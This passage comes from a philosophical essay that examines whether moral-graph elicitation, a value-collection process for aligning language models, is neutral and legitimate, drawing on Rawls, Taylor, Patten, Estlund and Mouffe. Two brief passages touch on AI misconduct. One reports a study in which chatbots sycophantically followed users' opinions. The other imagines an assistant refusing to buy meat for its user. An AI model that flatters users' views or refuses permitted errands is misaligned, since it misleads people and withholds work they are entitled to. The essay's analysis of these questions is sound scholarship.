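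The process excludes the egalitarian's main claim as ideological because it argues for one social arrangement over another. This is even-handed in one respect, since it also excludes a conservative's claim that families should look after their own. But without either claim, the model advises the daughter on how to manage under the present arrangement, which the egalitarian wants to change. The personal items on the egalitarian's card might well win, but the only part of her politics left in the advice would then be a suggestion that the daughter ask her brother to help.

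The woman may next ask whether the government ought to pay for her mother's care, which is the question the egalitarian cares about. Human deliberation stops just before that question, so the model has to answer it from its earlier training. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* argued that, in general, the choice of format mainly determines where visible human deliberation stops and a language model's hidden "common sense" takes over.

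### Does the form favor authenticity and growth?

The cards mostly preserve what each participant finds worth noticing, and mostly lose what the participant thinks is binding on everyone, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Someone could fairly suspect that the form suits an ethic in which a good life consists of being true to yourself and growing.

Liberal philosophers have faced a similar suspicion. In a 1973 passage that Patten quotes, Thomas Nagel objected that Rawls's supposedly neutral choice behind a veil of ignorance presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" on which the best thing is to follow one's own path unimpeded. Rawls's *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988) treats the charge of individualist bias as a misunderstanding and tries to correct it. Patten lists Kymlicka among those who have criticized Nagel's argument.

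No published critic appears to have accused moral-graph elicitation of favoring some moral outlooks over others, but the charge that it favors growth is persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the graph as a map of moral learning, which shows the values people have lived by and the wiser ones they moved on to. An arrow can therefore be drawn only if someone leaves a value behind. A woman who has kept the same vow for sixty years may be the wisest person in the sample, but her constancy gives the storywriter no change to describe. Benedictine monks promise continual conversion of life, so valuing growth isn't specifically modern or secular. But they also promise stability, and hope to grow deeper into the rule they started with. On the institute's definition, by contrast, a wiser value makes the old one unnecessary.

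The part about authenticity is harder to establish. The designers define a meaningful choice as one "implicated in one's character or identity", but a person's identity may consist in serving God or her family, and one of the trial's criteria was about finding people with more wisdom and life experience than oneself. Taylor, whom the designers follow, defended authenticity as a moral ideal in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) and argued that it makes sense only if some things matter independently of our choosing them. A card can mention such things, though no rule requires it to.

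Card titles like "Embodied Authenticity" and "Faith-anchored personal growth" sound like American self-help, but this may have little to do with the form of the cards, since the participants were American and GPT-4 wrote the cards. Researchers could separate these causes by running the same interviews in Lagos and Seoul, with two or three models as interviewers. If the winning cards were still about personal growth, the form would be the most likely explanation.

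### Taylor's complaint about procedural ethics

Taylor had a broader objection to theories that claim to rest on form. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he criticized modern moral philosophers, including Kantians and utilitarians, for focusing on right action and procedures for determining it while avoiding the question of what is good. He thought they were moved by strong ideals, such as freedom, altruism and universal concern, but that their theories left them no way to admit it. In the online discussion *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a reader recalls Taylor's argument that the early utilitarians "smuggled in" older moral sources, and doubts that current attempts to give AI a moral function to maximize have done any better.

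The complaint fits only part of moral-graph elicitation. The interview addresses the question of what is good by asking people what they find worth cherishing, and here the designers have learned from Taylor. The filters and the ranking are more open to the complaint. They rest on the convictions that ordinary people's experience contains wisdom, that an answer everyone can accept is better than a victory for one side, and that people can learn from each other's changes of heart. These are attractive ideals, and the institute has stated some of them openly, especially the second. Taylor would object to presenting them as a neutral grammar. He wanted philosophers to state such goods and defend them, so his objection doesn't require the institute to give them up.

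Patten defends neutrality while accepting that it rests on values that aren't neutral. He calls it a "downstream" value because it follows from those other values. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. Similarly, he thinks a state should usually be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity to live by the ideas of the good they hold. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* also suggests that liberals might accept that their neutrality is shallow compared with the commitments behind it.

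This approach would give the institute a better reason to keep white supremacy out of the graph than its definition of a value does. On Patten's account, someone who wants to deny other people a fair opportunity contradicts himself if he demands one for his own view. The same reasoning doesn't justify excluding the egalitarian or the believer, because their views about an aging mother don't threaten anyone else's chance to live by different views.

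### "No method is neutral"

*Full-Stack Alignment* also answers critics by arguing that every way of eliciting values needs a theory of value. There are infinitely many pairs of options a researcher could ask somebody to compare, so she has to pick a few. To find out whether a man values integrity, she might ask him to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or ask whether he would keep a promise under pressure. She can only think of these questions if she already has some idea of what integrity is. The paper concludes that researchers should admit this dependence and stop pretending that preferences are free of theory.

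This is correct, so the institute can't be expected to approach participants with no theory at all. But some methods may still be more partial than others. Similarly, every flat map of the Earth distorts something, but the Mercator projection makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, which is about fourteen times larger, while other projections show their relative areas correctly.

One difference is that the values interviewer uses a theory to decide which answers count, as well as to choose the questions. The researcher who studies integrity uses hers only to choose the questions, and then records whichever option the man prefers, even if it appalls her. A participant can get around a badly chosen question more easily than a rule that excludes her kind of answer.

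Eliciting preferences also favors some moral outlooks over others. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that people who act from a social role, or as members of a group, may not be pursuing any private ranking of outcomes. Someone who follows role and ritual might therefore prefer a values card to a preference comparison, while an egalitarian would rather have people vote on her statement. The fairest method available for one outlook can be among the worst for another.

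Researchers could measure this by recruiting fifty people of each of the five outlooks, putting them through the interview, and showing the resulting cards to other people who share each outlook, mixed in with cards from the rest. If Confucians could usually pick out other Confucians' cards, but egalitarians couldn't tell theirs from anyone else's, the process would be putting egalitarians at a greater disadvantage. The trial compared Republicans with Democrats, but people with any of these outlooks could belong to either party.

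### Aim, justification and effect

The process does well on neutrality of aim. Nothing suggests that the designers meant to favor secular people over religious ones, or the left over the right, and they made some effort to find out whether ideological participants felt cheated. They intended to exclude a few outlooks, such as white supremacy, and Patten's account would allow them to do so openly. They also wanted the graph to favor wiser values, but they let participants say which values were wiser.

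The justification for the process is only partly neutral. A person of any outlook could want a graph that is easy to inspect and that catchy slogans can't sway, and these are good reasons for using something like a card. But Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that their kind of value is closer than goals or preferences to what people "really care about", and they rank values because they believe in moral learning. The egalitarian has no reason to accept the first argument, and the believer may not accept the second when moral learning leads away from obedience.

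Perfectionists believe that a government may promote better ways of living over worse ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, they can still ask it to be neutral between ideals that reason can't rank. A moral graph likewise promotes the value that people judge wiser and makes no recommendation when they can't agree on one, though it relies on votes where the perfectionist relies on reason. Perfectionists like Joseph Raz, who rejected state neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), wouldn't consider this limited neutrality a defect, but it is awkward for anyone who claims not to impose a vision of flourishing.

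The process does not have neutral effects on moral outlooks, and no method could. A believer whose card reaches the vote and loses has no special grievance. Patten's neutrality of treatment is a fairer standard than neutrality of effects, but the process falls short of it before voting starts, because it excludes the egalitarian's view by not counting it as a value.

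## Who should choose the theory of value behind a public process?

A court may refuse to let a jury hear what a witness's neighbor told her, even if the jurors would find it useful. The rule against hearsay is open to dispute, and some countries do without it. Most people still accept the verdicts, partly because lawyers can argue about how the rule applies and a legislature can change it.

Moral-graph elicitation also excludes things participants would like to contribute. The institute has been open about this, publishing its definitions and code. But participants had no equivalent of the lawyer or the legislature. They could edit their own cards and vote on stories, but they couldn't vote on what counts as a value or what "wiser" means.

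### Input and output legitimacy

Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target legitimate if the people a model affects recognize and endorse the values behind it. Drawing on political scientists such as Fritz Scharpf, they divide legitimacy into two parts. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe it collected input from an appropriate group and counted it appropriately. It has output legitimacy if its outcomes compare well with those of other known processes, seem like good compromises among the groups concerned, and can be checked in some way.

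By this definition, input legitimacy depends on what participants believe, so a rigged election could have it as long as nobody found out. The definition suits sociologists who study why people obey governments, but a philosopher would also ask whether the process deserves people's trust, which a survey can't establish.

The designers acknowledge two gaps in their survey. They did not ask whether people thought the trial had consulted an appropriate group, which matters because the participants were all Americans, while ChatGPT answers people all over the world. For outputs, they collected opinions only about the graph, although full output legitimacy would also depend on what people thought of a trained model's behavior and its effects on society.

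Neither kind of legitimacy clearly covers the theory of value. A participant could believe that the institute had consulted the right people and counted their votes honestly, without noticing that the interviewer had set aside part of her answer. Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist whom the paper cites, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output, including whether the process is transparent and accountable. The definitions of a value and of wisdom fall under this third kind. The designers could have tested it with one more survey question, asking participants whether the process had left out anything they thought should have counted.

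### Could the public choose the theory?

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen by lot, whether it should change its voting system. They studied the subject for months and recommended a new system, which nearly 58% of voters supported in a referendum the next year. The proposal still failed, because the government required 60%.

The citizens chose a rule for making decisions through a process whose own rules other people had set. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this the bootstrapping problem. Every democratic process relies on moral assumptions, for instance that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone. Some of the people affected may reasonably reject those assumptions, and if nothing justifies the process, its results aren't justified either. Steingrüber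 and Baum don't consider this argument decisive, but they think supporters of democratic alignment need to answer it.

A public vote on the definition of a value would face the same problem, because someone would have to write the options and set the threshold. It could still be an improvement. The citizens of British Columbia had far more influence over their voting system than people usually get, even though they didn't choose the threshold. But somebody has to make the first choice, and philosophers disagree about what could entitle anyone to make it.

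### Judging the theory by its results

One answer is that experts may choose the theory if it produces good results that people endorse. The institute's practice comes closest to this answer, since its designers took their definitions from philosophers and then pointed to participants' approval of the cards and the graph.

One argument for letting experts choose is that most people have never had to separate what they value as a means from what they value as an end, whereas Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang have spent much of their careers on such questions. Steingrüber and Baum also recommend considering hybrids, in which experts handle some steps and the public handles others. Moral-graph elicitation is already a hybrid, because experts decide what kind of consideration counts, and the public supplies the considerations and ranks them. The roles could also be reversed, with the public deciding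 whether claims about justice count and experts working out how to record them.

The usual mathematical argument for trusting a crowd is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters judge independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right about an arrow. The majority in a group of 15 would be right 79% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 would be right 98% of the time. Arrows in the trial could have had about 15 votes each on average. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 15 would be right 21% of the time, and adding voters would lower that further.

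Steingrüber and Baum warn that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions. Independence was a particular problem in the trial, because everyone who judged an arrow read a story by GPT-4, and a misleading story could push them all in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Even if it does, the voters' reliability can't justify the theory of value. A crowd might be excellent at telling whether curiosity clarifies what mattered about discipline, but that wouldn't show that clarification is what makes a value wiser.

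The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that democracy's value depends partly on its bringing intelligence to political problems. A coin toss would treat everyone equally, but few people want to govern that way. Estlund recognizes that this reasoning seems to lead to rule by a wise elite, and he resists that conclusion. He holds that being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. The arrangement must also be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. David Enoch has criticized the acceptability requirement, and Estlund has replied.

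Estlund would let the institute cite good results only to support a process that already met his requirement. The institute can't yet cite many, because nobody has used a model trained on the trial's graph. People may also approve of a graph without knowing anything about the definitions behind it, so their approval doesn't show that they endorse those definitions.

The experts could try to allow for their own disagreements. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", under which people give each moral theory a weight and choose the option with the best weighted score. A committee that was 60% confident in the institute's definition and 40% confident that values are claims about what people owe each other might then collect both kinds of values. Gabriel raises a problem for this sort of solution in a footnote to his 2020 paper on alignment. Other people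 will assign different weights, and the committee would still have to persuade them to accept its own.

### Reasons a critic could accept

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens who use political power over one another should be able to justify it by reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. This standard, known as public reason, rules out defending a law solely by claiming that one's own religion or philosophy is true, but it doesn't require everyone to agree with the decision.

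Gabriel applies the same idea to AI when he prefers fair principles to the true moral theory. Even if we discovered the true theory, he argued, we probably couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who disagreed. One alternative is Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see human rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because these rights have a good record of preventing harm.

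People might similarly accept values cards for different reasons. A monk could welcome them because he considers attention a spiritual discipline. A utilitarian could welcome them because they help a chatbot detect suffering. An egalitarian might accept them for personal advice but want a different process for politics. But all three could reject the claim that cards contain what people really care about, or that a value is wiser when it makes another unnecessary.

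The institute would then have to make a more modest claim for its process, perhaps that cards collect one useful kind of guidance and leave out some of people's most important convictions. A developer could use the graph to decide how gently to speak to the Christian girl, but couldn't cite it as the public's view of what she should hear about abortion. (Gabriel later became a co-author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, so he can hardly object to every theory of this kind.)

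Agreement of this sort can be shallow. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found they converged on principles such as fairness and transparency. The documents differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them, and some parts of the world, including Africa and Central Asia, had little say in them. He therefore wants a consensus to give concrete guidance and to last once people have seen the principles applied. Cards give fairly concrete guidance, but nobody can judge from a 15-minute session whether agreement on them would last.

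Steingrüber and Baum have the opposite worry, that people who disagree deeply may accept too little in common to guide a model. Developers would then have to add something more contentious, and people who disagreed with it could complain that it had been forced on them. In the abortion case, everyone might agree that the chatbot should be kind and truthful. That leaves open whether a truthful answer must mention what the participant who cited the commandment called murder.

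The standard should be more demanding when people can't easily go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If you can buy the meat yourself or use another assistant, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. If the assistant is the only practical way to shop, the people who set its values have taken away a choice. The institute wanted a single model for everybody, so it needs a stronger justification than a company offering one chatbot among many. Gabriel similarly suggests that legitimacy may matter little for weaker systems, but that systems that make decisions for a country or the world may need people's active endorsement.

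### Keeping the definitions in dispute

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that a search for acceptable terms can include everyone. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), she holds that consensus always excludes someone and that every social arrangement involves power. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) explains that she also distinguishes antagonism, in which people deny their opponents' legitimacy, from agonism, in which they fight hard, sometimes angrily, but accept each other as legitimate adversaries with a right to take part.

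By this standard, the values interviewer is too polite. It treated the woman who called abortion murder as neither an enemy nor an adversary. An adversary would have told her that she was wrong about the fetus, or that a chatbot shouldn't take sides. The interviewer thanked her and changed the subject. A follower of Mouffe would say that whoever defined "ideological statement" had already decided which convictions belong in public life, and had made that political decision look technical.

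Some recent work on AI takes up this thinking. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* connects Mouffe's ideas with "contestable AI", which builds in ways for people to intervene in a system's development. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot should keep disagreement visible within a conversation. They say it should admit the limits of any view it expresses, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons. The two models they tested, both since superseded, tended to follow the user's opinion and did poorly at revising their own on principled grounds.

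But a process that keeps its theory of value open to dispute still has one, because somebody has to decide which reasons are good ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring raises the question of whose idea of "principled" counts. In Mouffe's account, adversaries must share some democratic principles before the argument can begin. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recognizes that deliberation rests on commitments to equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification.

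A city council can argue about a park for ten years, but the girl wants an answer tonight, so developers have to settle on some definition of value for now. They could set a date for reopening it and publish objections in the meantime. Mouffe's view seems most useful as a reason to do this, because a definition that nobody can challenge will soon look like a fact about values.

### What designers could change

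The easiest remedy is to tell participants about the theory before they start. The interviewer could say, "We are collecting things people pay attention to. We leave out opinions about laws and claims about what people owe each other." In the trial, the designers conveyed what they meant by "wiser" through the stories, and they admit in a footnote that participants may not have understood the word in the same way. No published trial of the process appears to have tested a plain explanation. An explanation might lead people to give the answers the institute wants, so the designers should give it to half the participants and compare the two groups. If approval fell among those who knew what the process leaves out, the finding that 89% felt well represented would be less impressive.

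A second improvement would be a button marked "No card fits me", with space to explain why. Nevada has given voters a similar option, "None of These Candidates", in statewide races since the 1970s, although it can't win. Polis also comes close, because participants can reject every statement they see and write one of their own. The trial let people ask for changes to a card, but the designers don't report a separate category for people who thought the format itself was wrong.

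Such answers would need to be counted within each group. If 25 of 500 participants are strict Kantians and ten of them press the button, an overall satisfaction score would hide the problem, because those ten are 40% of the Kantians but only 2% of the sample.

Letting participants amend the definitions would go further. Klingefjord and colleagues partly modeled their process on Wikipedia, where many people work on a shared structure and ultimately approve of it. But Wikipedia's editors also write most of the rules about what belongs in an article, while the trial's participants could only add material under the institute's rules. The definition of a value is one sentence, so a group of citizens could reasonably debate it over a weekend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about norms, arguing that people can agree on high-level standards for a system without negotiating every detail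 of how it works.

The citizens might propose that a card may also state what people owe each other. This would disrupt the software, which matches cards by what they tell people to attend to. A majority could also narrow the definition to exclude a minority's values. The organizers could guard against this by letting a modest number of participants widen the definition but requiring a large majority to narrow it. They should also let people read the original proposals, because summaries by language models tend to underrepresent minority views, as *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* reports. British Columbia shows that ordinary citizens can handle a technical question about rules, but no one seems to have let participants rewrite the definition of a value in a process like this one.

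The remaining remedy is to run several formats in parallel, and it is the one researchers have come closest to trying. The institute did this with its Pol.is studies, and Bell and colleagues did it with their two constitutions, but neither project aimed to let the public choose between theories of value.

Organizers could collect cards from one group, statements from a second, and claims about what people owe each other from a third, using similar groups, and draft a reply to the girl from each set. If all three replies urged her to talk to someone she trusts, a developer could include that advice without deciding which theory of value was correct. If only the reply based on claims mentioned the fetus, the developer would know that the choice of format had determined whether the girl heard about it. The participants could then compare the three replies, with an explanation of what each format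 had left out, and say which one they would let a chatbot send.
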